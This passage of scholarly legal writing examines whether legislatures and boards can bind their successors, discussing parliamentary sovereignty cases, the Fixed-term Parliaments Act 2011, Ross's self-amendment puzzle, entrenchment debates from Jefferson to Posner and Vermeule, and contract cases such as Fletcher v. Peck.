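The law on that narrower question has since changed. The European Communities Act 1972 provided, in words much like those of 1919, that any Act "passed or to be passed" would take effect subject to European law. In 1990, at an interim stage of the *Factortame* litigation, the judges of the House of Lords suspended parts of a 1988 Act that favoured British-registered fishing boats. Many lawyers concluded that Parliament had bound its successors. Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, rejects that reading.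 He points out that both sides in the case accepted that the 1988 Act was meant to comply with European law, so the judges treated it as if it contained a clause saying so. He also reports Goldsworthy's suggestion that the 1972 Act could be a manner-and-form rule, which later Parliaments had to satisfy.

British courts now say that some statutes, including the Bill of Rights, are "constitutional" and that only clear words can override them. The firefighters in Young's example would get equal pay if the equal-pay Act were one of these statutes. But she thinks this protection is weak, since Parliament can still repeal such a statute expressly. It did so in 2018 with the European Communities Act 1972.

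Courts elsewhere have enforced much stronger restraints. In 1929 the legislature of the Australian state of New South Wales passed a law that no bill to abolish its upper house could go for royal assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. Repealing this provision also required a referendum. After an election, both houses passed one bill to repeal the provision and another to abolish the upper house, without holding a referendum. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*, members of the upper house sued to stop the bills. They won in the High Court of Australia in 1931 and again in 1932 before the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire.

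The legislature in *Trethowan* had bound itself, but it was not sovereign. The judges were enforcing a British statute of 1865 that allowed colonial legislatures to change their own constitutions only in the "manner and form" that the law in force required, which is where the phrase comes from. One of the judges, Owen Dixon, also considered the British Parliament. He thought that if it passed an Act with the same kind of referendum requirement, presenting a bill for royal assent without the referendum would be unlawful, and courts could say so if anyone raised the matter in time. His remark was not part of the decision, but it was the best judicial support that Jennings's side had for many years.

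*Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) concerned a limit that a British statute had placed on the South African parliament. Under the South Africa Act 1909, parliament could remove the voting rights of non-white citizens in the Cape only if both houses sat together and approved the change by a two-thirds majority. In 1951 the government put Coloured voters on a separate roll by an ordinary Act, which each house passed on its own by a simple majority. The government argued that the Statute of Westminster had freed South Africa from British control, so its parliament could pass any law it chose. The country's highest court unanimously held the Act void. The judges said that South Africa was a sovereign state, but that for this purpose its parliament was the two houses sitting together, which had not passed the Act.

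*Harris* prompted Wade's article. The decision shows that a parliament can be free of every outside authority and still be unable to legislate except in a prescribed way. It does not show that such a parliament can impose the restraint on itself, because Britain had imposed this one. The restraint also did not last. The government first had parliament declare itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down as well. The 1909 Act fixed the majority needed but did not protect the membership of the body that voted, so the government then enlarged the Senate by ordinary legislation, filled the new seats with supporters, and got its two-thirds majority in 1956.

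The Privy Council reached a similar result for Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in *Bribery Commissioner v Ranasinghe* (1965). Ceylon's constitution left the appointment of judges to an independent commission, and amendments needed two-thirds of the lower house, certified by the Speaker. An ordinary Act set up bribery tribunals whose members the government chose. One tribunal convicted Ranasinghe, and the Privy Council held that the tribunal had no lawful authority to do so. Lord Pearce said that a legislature, sovereign or not, cannot ignore the conditions for lawmaking in the instrument that gives it that power. Again, the conditions came from outside the legislature, in a constitution that Britain had issued in 1946, shortly before independence.

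None of these decisions concerns a sovereign parliament that had bound itself to a special procedure. New South Wales had bound itself but was subordinate to a higher law, while South Africa and Ceylon were independent but had inherited their restraints. A company is much closer to New South Wales, since its board also gets its powers from a law it did not make. Dicey's rule is therefore a poor reason to think that a board can never bind itself.

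The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, came closer to the question in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). The Parliament Act 1911 allows some bills to become law after a delay without the consent of the House of Lords as a legislative chamber. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to pass an Act shortening the delay, and it later used the shorter delay to pass the Hunting Act 2004, which banned hunting foxes with dogs. Supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 Act was invalid because the Commons had used a limited power to enlarge that power. All nine judges rejected the argument and upheld the ban.

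Several judges went further than the case required. Lord Steyn said that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority for specific purposes and that nobody could then disregard it. Baroness Hale reasoned that if Parliament can redefine itself "downwards", by dropping the need for the Lords' consent, it may also be able to redefine itself "upwards", by adding a special majority or a referendum. Young observes that such remarks do not bind later courts, and that the Parliament Acts made legislating easier. Making legislation easier to pass leaves later parliaments with all the powers they had before and an additional way to use them, whereas requiring a special majority or a referendum would make those powers harder to use.

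Lord Steyn also suggested that judges might refuse to accept an Act that abolished judicial review, the courts' power to check whether officials act lawfully. Judges, not Parliament itself, would impose this limit. Orakhelashvili (2021), in *Parliamentary Sovereignty before and beyond Brexit*, defends limits of this kind. He argues that Parliament's authority comes from the common law, the law that judges have developed, and that statutes exercise that authority but cannot be its source. Ekins answers that the courts are not free to undo the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty. If Orakhelashvili is right, Dicey overstated Parliament's power. But it hardly follows that Parliament can bind its successors, since a legislature that cannot decide the extent of its own authority would seem even less able to reduce it.

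The British Parliament has never directly tested whether it can bind later parliaments. According to Young, no British statute that requires a referendum has been "doubly entrenched", meaning that the requirement protects both itself and another rule from change. The European Union Act 2011 required referendums before the government could ratify certain European treaties, but none was ever held under the Act, and Parliament repealed it by ordinary legislation. Since 2016 the Scotland Act has declared the Scottish Parliament permanent unless the people of Scotland vote to abolish it. Ekins thinks that abolition without such a vote would be unconstitutional but lawful. On that view, the declaration is only a deterrent. OxPol defends laws of this sort on the same basis, as commitment devices that work by exposing politicians to embarrassment.

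### The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011

Before 2011, a British prime minister could ask the monarch to dissolve Parliament and so call an election whenever it suited the governing party, within a five-year limit. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who formed a coalition in 2010, agreed to end this. The House of Commons Library notes that a fixed term offered the coalition some stability by creating an expectation that the Parliament would run its course. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 scheduled elections every five years. An early election could be held only if the government lost a vote of no confidence and no government won a confidence vote within 14 days, or if two-thirds of the House of Commons voted for one. Senedd Research's *Triggering an early election* (2017) explains that the Act allowed no other way to dissolve Parliament, and so ended the monarch's power to do it.

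The two-thirds threshold applied to all seats in the House, including vacant ones. With 650 seats, a motion needed 434 votes in favour, so an MP staying away had the same effect as one voting against.

Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister, asked for an early election in April 2017, when the polls favoured her party. The motion passed by 522 votes to 13, according to UK Parliament's *MPs approve an early general election* (2017). Most Labour MPs supported it, although they did not have to help the government choose the timing of the election. It is awkward for an opposition that regularly criticises a government to vote to keep it in office.

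The threshold had more effect in 2019. Boris Johnson, May's successor, had lost his majority and wanted an election before 31 October, when Britain was due to leave the European Union. UK Parliament's *MPs vote against motion for an early general election* reports that his motion on 4 September got 298 votes to 56. It fell 136 votes short of the threshold, mainly because Labour abstained. Two more attempts also fell short, on 9 September with 293 votes to 46 and on 28 October with 299 to 70.

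The next day the government instead brought in a short bill stating that an election would take place on 12 December. A bill needs only a simple majority, and this one passed the Commons by 438 votes to 20. The Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019 provided for that one election without repealing or amending the Act of 2011, so the two-thirds rule stayed in place for the next.

The bypass made a difference, even though the 438 votes were more than the 434 that a motion would have needed. The Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party had already signalled that they would support an election by bill. Once they supported one, Labour could no longer prevent it by abstaining, and Labour agreed to an election. The bill also fixed the polling day, which a motion would have left to a prime minister whom the opposition did not trust.

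While it was in force, the Act disabled the prime minister, in the sense used earlier, because a request to the monarch for a dissolution no longer had any legal effect. It also disabled a bare majority of the Commons from calling an election by motion. It did not disable Parliament, which could set an election date by an ordinary Act whenever it liked. Young stresses that the two-thirds rule was never a condition for making valid law. It is as if the seven-member board required six votes to release a hazardous product but let any four members repeal that requirement.

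The rule still made an early election harder to call. The Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act* points out that a bill for an early election also had to pass the Lords and could be amended, so a government that used one risked losing control of its terms. Johnson got his election about two months later than he had wanted, and after the date for leaving the European Union had moved. But much of this delay came from his weak position in the Commons. A prime minister with a safe majority could have passed the same bill in days, and May had considered using such a bill in 2017.

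Both main parties promised in 2019 to repeal the Act, and Parliament did so in 2022, again by an ordinary majority. Repeal was less simple than Dicey's rule might suggest because, as the House of Commons Library had reported, experts disagreed about whether the monarch's old power would return if Parliament merely struck out the Act that had replaced it. The Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 therefore provides that the power can be used again as if the 2011 Act had never existed.

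## Amendment rules that protect themselves from amendment

An ordinary bill could override the two-thirds rule in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act. A drafter who wanted to prevent this would make the rule apply to its own amendment. Some legal philosophers have doubted that this makes sense, because the rule would then authorise a change to itself.

### Ross's puzzle

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave the best-known version of the difficulty in "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law", an article in the journal *Mind* in 1969. His example was Article 88 of the Danish constitution, which lays down how to amend the constitution. Suppose the Danes use Article 88 to replace Article 88 with a different procedure. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, sets out the reasoning that is supposed to make the new clause valid, which runs roughly as follows:

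1. The Danes may amend the constitution by procedure Q, and in no other way.
2. By procedure Q, they have adopted a clause under which they may amend the constitution by procedure R, and in no other way.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and they may amend the constitution by procedure R, and in no other way.

Line 3 contradicts line 1, but a valid argument cannot lead from consistent premises to the denial of one of them. Ross thought that a legal rule gets its validity from an earlier rule by this kind of inference, so the new clause seemed to have no validity.

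He compared the clause to a father whose son must obey him in everything. If the father tells the son to stop obeying him, and the son makes his own decisions because he was told to, the son is still obeying. The father could end the son's independence with a new order.

Ross considered the possibility that no legal procedure can change Article 88, and that a new clause replaces it only when people come to accept the new one. He rejected this because the Danish public, politicians and courts would all consider it illegal to try to change Article 88 by any procedure other than its own.

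Ross's solution was to deny that Article 88 is the highest rule. He placed above it an unwritten rule to obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. Parents do something similar when they tell their children to obey the babysitter and anyone she appoints to replace her. The second babysitter gets her authority from the parents' order, which stays the same. In his view, a new amendment clause likewise gets its authority from the unwritten rule, which nobody can legally change.

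There is little reason to believe this unwritten rule exists. Virgílio Afonso da Silva points out in *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) that one could just as easily make up a rule that lets citizens resist any successor. He also reports an objection by Norbert Hoerster, who imagines islanders whose ancestors have replaced their amendment clause 99 times. To find out how to amend their constitution, the islanders would look at the current clause and have no interest in what the first settlers accepted.

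Most people's first reply to Ross is that the old and new clauses are never in force at the same time. Only procedure Q is valid until Monday and only procedure R is valid from Tuesday, which is consistent. Ratti objects that this assumes the new clause replaces the old one, which requires either an explicit repeal or a rule that later law prevails. The American philosopher Peter Suber, whose book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) is the fullest treatment of the subject, objects that the new clause must still get its authority from the old clause it contradicts. Neither objection seems to defeat the reply. Legal systems normally do have a rule that later law prevails, and authority often outlasts its source, as when a manager keeps her job after the directors who appointed her have left.

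Ross also argued that sentences that refer to themselves are meaningless, because anyone who tries to work out what "this very statement is false" is about just gets the same words back. H. L. A. Hart answered him in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964). He argued that a clause that forbids any amendment to a section, "including this section", also refers to the section's other contents, so readers know what it covers and the self-reference does no harm. Hart also argued that passing a law is not a deduction. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) notes that his wider theory hardly needed this defence, because it makes a new highest rule valid if officials accept it, however it came about.

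Suber takes up that theory. He agrees with Ross that the inference is contradictory but denies that this matters, because a rule is law when the courts, officials and public accept it as law. Wade had similarly traced Parliament's authority to the practice of judges. Suber compares a constitution to a contract with a clause forbidding changes. The parties can still agree to drop the clause, because it got its force from their agreement.

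Suber's evidence is mainly American. He counts 47 states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and he found no court that had struck down such a change for any reason. In 1950, for example, Illinois used its amendment procedure to raise the number of amendments that could go forward at one time from one to three. This is good evidence that self-amendment is lawful in the United States. But general acceptance explains settled cases better than disputed ones. If a board splits four to three over whether a repeal was valid, there is no general acceptance to appeal to, so somebody has to decide whether the repeal stands.

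Da Silva reaches the opposite conclusion from Suber. He argues that a body that gets its power from a higher authority cannot change the limits of that power, so a new amendment clause always breaks legal continuity, even if everyone accepts it and no political upheaval follows. On this view, Illinois's 1950 change to its amendment clause was a legal revolution, which is hard to believe.

Ross's puzzle depends on the absence of a higher law that could validate the change, so it is less serious for a company. Company law stands above a company's own rules and can authorise the company to replace a voting rule, so the rule does not have to authorise its own replacement.

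### Two-step repeal

Suppose the seven-member board adds a line to its resolution on hazardous products: "Only six of seven members may change this resolution." If the line covers the resolution but not itself, four members can repeal it like any ordinary rule. The same four can then repeal the resolution and release the product, so the line delays them only by one extra vote.

Suber assumes that a protecting clause can be removed in this way unless it also protects itself. Da Silva calls this "double amendment" and discusses a proposal to use it in Brazil. The Brazilian constitution of 1988 bars any amendment aimed at abolishing the federation, free elections, the separation of powers or individual rights, but does not include the bar itself among the protected items. Manoel Gonçalves Ferreira Filho argued that Congress could therefore remove an item from the list with one amendment and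 abolish it with another. He pointed out that some German states, such as Hesse, expressly protect the protecting clause, so drafters can do this if they want to.

Da Silva thinks such wording is redundant, because a legislature cannot remove the limits on its own power, just as a president cannot extend his. That may be right where a constitution comes from a higher authority than the legislature. The argument is little help to a board that wrote the added line itself, because the line rests only on the same power the board now wants to use to remove it.

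One section of the amendment article in New Mexico's constitution allows only a convention to change the section that sets out the ordinary way to amend. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the protecting section. Suber describes this advice as the nearest thing in American legal history to official approval of such a repeal. No court ruled on the question, and attempts to repeal the protecting section in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

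The board can avoid the dispute by adding a few words: "Only six of seven members may change this resolution or this line." Repealing the line then also takes six votes, so repealing it first no longer makes the resolution easier to change. Two members can now preserve the resolution, whereas before it took four. Suber notes that company charters that require special majorities usually protect those requirements in this way.

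Four members may still be able to evade the rule by enlarging the board and filling the new seats with allies, as the South African government did with its Senate, or by deciding that the product falls below the hazard level. The drafter therefore also has to protect the size of the board and specify who measures the hazard.

### Rules that nobody may amend

Some constitutions go further and contain rules that no majority can amend. Amendments to Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, ordinarily need two-thirds of both houses of parliament. But Article 79(3) bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making law, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Schönberger writes in *Lisbon* (2009) that the framers of 1949 wanted to stop anyone from dismantling democracy by apparently legal means.

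The Federal Constitutional Court enforces Article 79(3). If parliament had the last word instead, the two-thirds majority that passed an amendment would also decide whether it breached the article. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the European Union, the Court held that no branch of the German state may dispose of the essential elements of the constitution. According to a press release from the Court, a citizen who complains that a law violates her right to vote can also have the Court review whether the law encroaches on the principles in Article 79(3). This matters because the parties that voted for an amendment have no reason to challenge it.

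An outside court can still read the clause narrowly. In 1970 the German judges upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones without review by the ordinary courts. Da Silva reports that German legal scholars almost unanimously rejected the decision. Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects, so its text seems to permit two-step repeal, although few German scholars think such a repeal is allowed.

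Article V of the United States Constitution has a similar gap. Amendments normally need ratification by three-quarters of the states, but no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Article V does not expressly protect this proviso from amendment, so thirty-eight of the fifty states might try to delete it first and then reduce the smaller states' votes. According to Suber, most commentators read the proviso as protecting itself, because it would otherwise be pointless. He thinks the best reading is that repeal would need every state's consent, since any of them might then lose its equal vote.

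It is less clear who would enforce the proviso. Federal courts might, but in *Coleman v. Miller* (1939) the Supreme Court left some disputes over ratification to Congress, which is itself part of the amending process. No amendment has raised the question in court. The ordinary threshold for ratification may provide most of the protection, since thirteen states can block any amendment and far more than thirteen benefit from equal votes in the Senate.

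India's constitution lists no unamendable rules. In *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), however, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". In 1976, during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, parliament amended the amendment article to declare that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. This was in effect the first step of a two-step repeal, which removes the limit on amendment before changing what the limit protects. In *Minerva Mills v Union of India* (1980), the Court struck down the new clauses, holding that a limited amending power is itself part of the basic structure and that parliament cannot use a limited power to make it unlimited.

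The Indian limit is not written in the constitution. It has held because judges outside parliament apply it and governments have obeyed them, but nobody restrains the judges in the same way. In 2015 they used the doctrine to strike down an amendment, passed almost unanimously, that would have given ministers and other non-judges a say in choosing judges. A body that lets an outsider make the final decision has to accept the outsider's mistakes and interests along with its protection.

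### Keeping the power or giving it up

A body can free itself from a rule by changing it, unless it has given up the power to do so. It then stays bound even if the rule turns out to be a mistake. If the board had managed to put its resolution beyond all amendment, the seven members could not release the product without the safeguard even if they all came to think the safeguard was useless.

A six-vote threshold lies between these positions because it prevents four or five members from changing the rule but allows any six to do so. It works only if changing the threshold itself also takes six votes and someone other than the majority applies the rule. Suppose four members vote to repeal the line that protects the threshold, and the chair, who is one of them, declares the motion carried. The secretary records the repeal, and the chief executive, who answers to the same four, ships the product.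 Under the board's own rules the repeal is void, but the other three members can do little about it unless they can go to a judge, or someone else whose decision the four cannot vote down.

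## Whether new members are bound by their predecessors' commitments

Even if a board protects its resolution with a six-vote threshold and someone outside the majority enforces it, the threshold will eventually restrain directors who never voted for it. It is odd to call that self-binding, because Ulysses asked to be tied up, while the new directors are bound by people who have left the board.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster treated a constitution as a society's way of binding itself. He largely withdrew that view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), citing the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought Seip's claim was too strong but close to the truth. Constitution-makers typically restrain future governments, later generations and their own political opponents.

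Most rules that are meant to last mainly bind people other than those who voted for them. This affects how the rules can be justified, because new members, unlike Ulysses, who asked to be tied to the mast, did not consent in advance. One exception came in May 1791, when the French assembly that was writing a constitution barred its own members from sitting in the next legislature.

### Whether a group is one agent over time

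One reply is that the board itself consented and is still the same board. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea behind this reply, that a group can be an agent in its own right, with views that are not simply those of most of its members. Pettit had earlier used the example of a political party that votes on taxes in March, defence spending in June and other spending in September. Suppose the party has three members and will not borrow, so it cannot hold taxes down and also raise both kinds of spending.

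| | Hold taxes down | Raise defence spending | Raise other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cora | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the party wants a programme it can carry out, it has to keep track of its earlier decisions and sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. List and Pettit think a group that does this has a mind of its own in a modest but real sense. Such a group can survive a complete change of members, as a company or a court does.

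This seems right, but it doesn't show that the earlier decision should prevail. The party could also make its programme consistent by dropping its March decision on taxes. A person is one agent throughout her life, and she may still change her mind. If the board is one agent over time, the new directors inherit the resolution as their own board's decision, along with the power to repeal it.

### Joint commitment

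The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from smaller groups. If two people are walking together and one turns back without a word, the other has grounds for complaint, even if neither promised anything. Gilbert argues that this is because they had a *joint commitment* to walk together as a body. Unless they have some special understanding, they can rescind the commitment only together, and until they do, each owes it to the other to carry on.

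On Gilbert's view, people can jointly commit themselves to accept whatever a certain person or procedure decides. All seven directors of a board are, on that view, committed to treating a majority vote as the board's decision. Four of them can therefore repeal a resolution, even if it takes all the parties to rescind a joint commitment. But the same four cannot declare, when they lose a vote, that majority votes no longer count. A director who ignores a vote wrongs her colleagues, and saying that she has privately changed her mind does not excuse her.

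A new member can become a party to a commitment much as the others did, by openly showing that she is ready to take part on the existing terms. A director who accepts her seat, attends meetings and votes has surely done this. Her obligations are then to her present colleagues. It is less clear whether directors who have left keep a say in releasing the board from the commitment. If they did, a founder who had moved abroad could refuse to release the board for the rest of his life, so it is more plausible that members give up their say when they leave.

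Gilbert's account therefore explains how new members can owe it to the others to follow a rule they never voted for. But because the members owe this obligation to one another, it does not stop them from dropping the rule together, or by whatever majority they have agreed to accept.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He was writing from Paris as the French were starting on their new constitution. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take what it produces while they are alive. He argued that if the dead could burden the land with debts, it would belong to them instead.

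Jefferson argued that an heir must pay his father's debts out of the land he inherits only because society has made this a condition of inheriting. No higher authority exists to impose such a condition on successive generations, so in his view they have the same relationship as two independent nations.

Jefferson then calculated how long a commitment could last. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and live to the ages given in a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. At any moment, 348,417 of its members would be over 21, and half of those would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. He argued that the majority that made a commitment no longer exists after that time, so a nation cannot validly contract a debt for more than 19 years, and its laws and constitution expire after the same period.

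By Jefferson's reasoning, a board's resolution lapses once most of the directors who adopted it have left, unless the new board adopts it again. On a seven-member board where one of the original directors retires each year, that happens after four years.

Jefferson argued that laws should expire even though later generations could repeal them. The power of repeal "is not an equivalent", he wrote, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. He conceded that it might be equivalent if the majority could always get its way fairly and without impediment. A small board comes close to meeting that condition, so his argument has little force against an ordinary resolution, but much more against one that takes six votes to repeal.

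### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that Jefferson's idea was a great one but did not fit human affairs in all respects. He divided public acts into constitutions, laws containing stipulations that the legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. He objected on practical grounds to letting constitutions and ordinary laws expire. If all laws lapsed on a known date, he argued, most property rights would lapse with them, and people who wanted to revive the old arrangements would struggle violently with people who wanted new ones.

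Debts are among the laws that the legislature cannot revoke at will, and on debts Madison thought Jefferson was wrong in theory as well. A nation may borrow to repel an invasion whose harm would have lasted for generations. The living enjoy what the dead paid for or built, so it is fair for them to take over the cost, as long as they aren't charged more than they received.

Jefferson and Madison were closer on debt than this suggests. Jefferson's most persuasive example was a French generation that borrows from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry" and leaves its children to repay the loan. Madison's principle would also free the children from the debt, because they received nothing from it. Both rules would be hard for a lender to work with. Jefferson's would limit loans to 19 years, and Madison's would require the lender to know whether the borrower had spent the money well.

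Madison used tacit assent to explain why laws bind people who never voted for them, and he thought we may infer it wherever nobody expressly dissents. He pointed out that majority rule needs it too. A majority has no natural right to bind a minority, so everyone must first have agreed to be governed by majorities. Without tacit assent, a society would have to get each new member's express agreement to majority rule or pass every law again unanimously whenever somebody joined.

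David Hume had already made the standard objection in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language cannot really choose to leave his country, so his staying is not consent. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. This objection is a serious problem for Madison's account of nations but a much smaller one for boards, because directors choose to join and can usually resign.

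A new director who accepts the board's rules also accepts the rule that four votes can change the others. She has therefore not accepted that the resolution on hazardous products should never change.

### Disagreement and rules that make choice possible

Jeremy Waldron's objection that later majorities are not like Ulysses at the mast is especially strong when the later majority consists of different people. His book *Law and Disagreement* (1999) gives the example of Bridget, a woman torn over religion. She decides firmly for faith in a personal God, locks up the theological books that had made her doubt, and gives a friend the keys with instructions never to return them. Some months later the doubts come back and she asks for the keys.

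A friend who holds a drinker's car keys should keep them until the drinker is sober. Bridget's friend doesn't have that justification, because Bridget is thinking about the same question as before and has come to a different view. If the friend keeps the keys, he takes one side in her argument with herself. Waldron thinks that constitutional limits on later majorities usually resemble Bridget's case. So does the case of a new board that reads new test results and concludes, perhaps mistakenly but not from weakness of will, that the old hazard level was too strict.

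Stephen Holmes gives a partial answer in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), where he compares constitutional rules with the rules of grammar or chess. A ban on smoking restricts something people could do anyway, but without the rule that bishops move diagonally nobody could play chess. Similarly, rules about elections and votes allow a later majority to make decisions at all. Holmes also points out that a majority that abolished elections would take away the freedom of the majorities after it, so a limit on each majority can protect the power of the others.

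This is a good answer for rules about notice of meetings, the counting of votes and the election of directors. The resolution on hazardous products is different, since the board could meet and vote without it. Holmes's second point may still give it some support. If the company cannot recall the product once it is out, four directors who release it have decided the matter for every later board, whereas directors who wait leave their successors free to choose. That is a reason to make irreversible steps harder to take than reversible ones, but it does not apply to rules in general.

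### The case for letting legislatures entrench statutes

Most American lawyers accept a version of Dicey's rule that one legislature may not bind the next. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue for discarding it. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and provides that only a two-thirds majority may repeal either the ban or this provision. They think Congress should be free to pass such statutes unless they violate some other part of the Constitution.

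Posner and Vermeule start from the premise that entrenchment is possible. The entrenching provision protects itself, so a later majority cannot simply remove it first. The majority might instead try to evade the ban, say by closing a protected park and reopening it as a "recreational area". They reply that courts and legislatures have to deal with evasion of every kind of law, from tax statutes to the Constitution, and nobody concludes that those laws are impossible.

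Posner and Vermeule next argue that nothing in the Constitution forbids entrenchment. Critics since Blackstone have said that each legislature has the same authority as the one before. Posner and Vermeule reply that legislatures would still have the same formal authority if each could bind its successors. They also compare entrenchment with sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a set date. A sunset clause prevents a later Congress from keeping the law by doing nothing, and everyone agrees that Congress may pass one.

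In the *California Law Review* in 2003, John Roberts (the law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky argued that one Congress cannot bind a later one. They relied on the clause that lets each house "determine the Rules of its Proceedings", which they read as giving every Congress equal and full authority over how it passes laws. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, objects that this reading assumes its conclusion. The clause does not specify whether each house's authority over its procedure is, in Hart's terms, continuing, so that no house can limit its successors, or self-embracing, so that it can. Doran adds that no clause expressly permits entrenchment either, so the text seems to favor neither side.

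One premise of Posner and Vermeule's argument is that entrenchment does nothing that ordinary laws don't already do. Suppose Congress wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It could ban them and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, or it could replace the park's smooth concrete paths with gravel. A later majority might want bicycles back but not be willing to pay for new concrete. Posner and Vermeule say that in both cases an earlier majority has made it too hard for a later one to get what it wants, whether by changing the institutions or by changing the park. Levinson and Sachs (2015) likewise call the case for policing formal entrenchment but not its functional equivalents "uneasy", and their examples of ways to shape the political community include gerrymandering and the admission of new states.

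The comparison is clever, but the two cases differ in who decides. The gravel makes choosing concrete paths more expensive, but a majority that wants them can still decide for itself whether they are worth the money. A majority that falls short of two-thirds has to win over some of its opponents, who may refuse whatever they are offered, so the two-thirds rule gives those opponents part of the decision.

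Posner and Vermeule add that entrenchment is useful. Lenders might charge a government less interest if repudiating the debt took a supermajority. Members of Congress might all agree that some military bases should close, yet each expects to give in when voters protest the closing of their local base, so all would be better off if they could commit in advance. Roberts and Chemerinsky thought the power dangerous because a radical majority could entrench its policies during a brief time in office. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, warns of abuse by special interests and unfairness between generations.

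Posner and Vermeule answer that a reckless majority can already abolish the military or give away the treasury, and that we accept this because legislatures also need the power to do good. This is the weakest part of their case, because the usual remedy for a bad law is to repeal it, and entrenchment takes away that remedy. Their claim that the balance varies by subject is stronger. Doran agrees on this point, and finds commitment more attractive for government debt than for national security, where conditions change quickly.

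The debate also leaves open who would enforce an entrenched statute. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should, and say only that a later statute violating the entrenchment would be illegal. Sterk argues that their case is incoherent unless they settle the question of enforcement. Doran doubts that any answer would help, because each house of Congress judges its own procedure. A later Congress that ignores an entrenched statute and treats its own contrary act as law makes that act valid by doing so.

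Posner and Vermeule cited the Senate's rules as a classic example of entrenchment, and noted that later Senates had obeyed them. One rule required sixty votes to end debate on most business, and another kept the rules in force until the Senate changed them by the procedure they set out. But in November 2013 the Senate voted 52 to 48 to interpret the sixty-vote rule as requiring only a simple majority for most nominations. Another majority did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Both votes left the text of the rule unchanged.

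### Why debts and contracts survive

If a company takes out a ten-year loan and all the directors who approved it have left by the sixth year, the company still owes the money. The borrower was the company itself, a *legal person* that can hold rights and duties in its own name, and it still exists although its directors have changed. The lender does not need to show that the new directors agreed to the loan.

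Posner and Vermeule argue against the legal scholar Julian Eule, who thought that boards could commit future boards by contract, because shareholders intend them to have this power, but that Congress could not commit future Congresses. Posner and Vermeule answer that the public presumably wants Congress to be able to act for the future too. They mention a possible difference: people who buy shares later do so voluntarily, at a price that reflects the company's existing contracts, while nobody chooses to be born into a country's commitments. They think this does not support Eule's distinction, because ordinary statutes also affect people who never agreed to them.

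The company's continued existence as a legal person cannot fully explain why the loan binds the new board, because the resolution on hazardous products also outlasts the directors who passed it, and the new board can repeal that without paying anyone. The loan is different because the lender can refuse to release the company, and Bodin's contracts differ from his laws in the same way. Three United States Supreme Court decisions show what happens when a government has given an outsider such a claim and a later legislature changes its mind.

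In 1795 the legislature of Georgia sold about 35 million acres of western land to four companies for $500,000, after the buyers had bribed many of its members. Voters threw most of them out, and in 1796 a new legislature cancelled the sale. By then people who had no part in the bribery had bought some of the land. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature can repeal any law that an earlier one could pass. But he held that it cannot undo what people have already done under the law, such as acquire land. The Constitution also forbids states to pass any "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and he held that the grant was a contract. Georgia's cancellation was therefore void against the later buyers, because the state was disabled, in the terms used earlier, from revoking their title.

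In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court held that no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. Mississippi had chartered a company in 1867 to run a lottery for 25 years, in return for $5,000 and a yearly payment. A new state constitution banned lotteries soon afterwards, and the state took the operators to court. They argued that the charter was a contract. The Court ruled that a lottery charter is only a permission that the state may withdraw, so Mississippi could enforce the ban without compensating the company.

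*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) offers a middle course between holding a government to its promise and freeing it from that promise. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In exchange, the regulators agreed to let the buyers count goodwill, an accounting asset, towards their legally required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this practice. Three institutions that had relied on the agreements sued. Regulators had already seized two of them for having too little capital.

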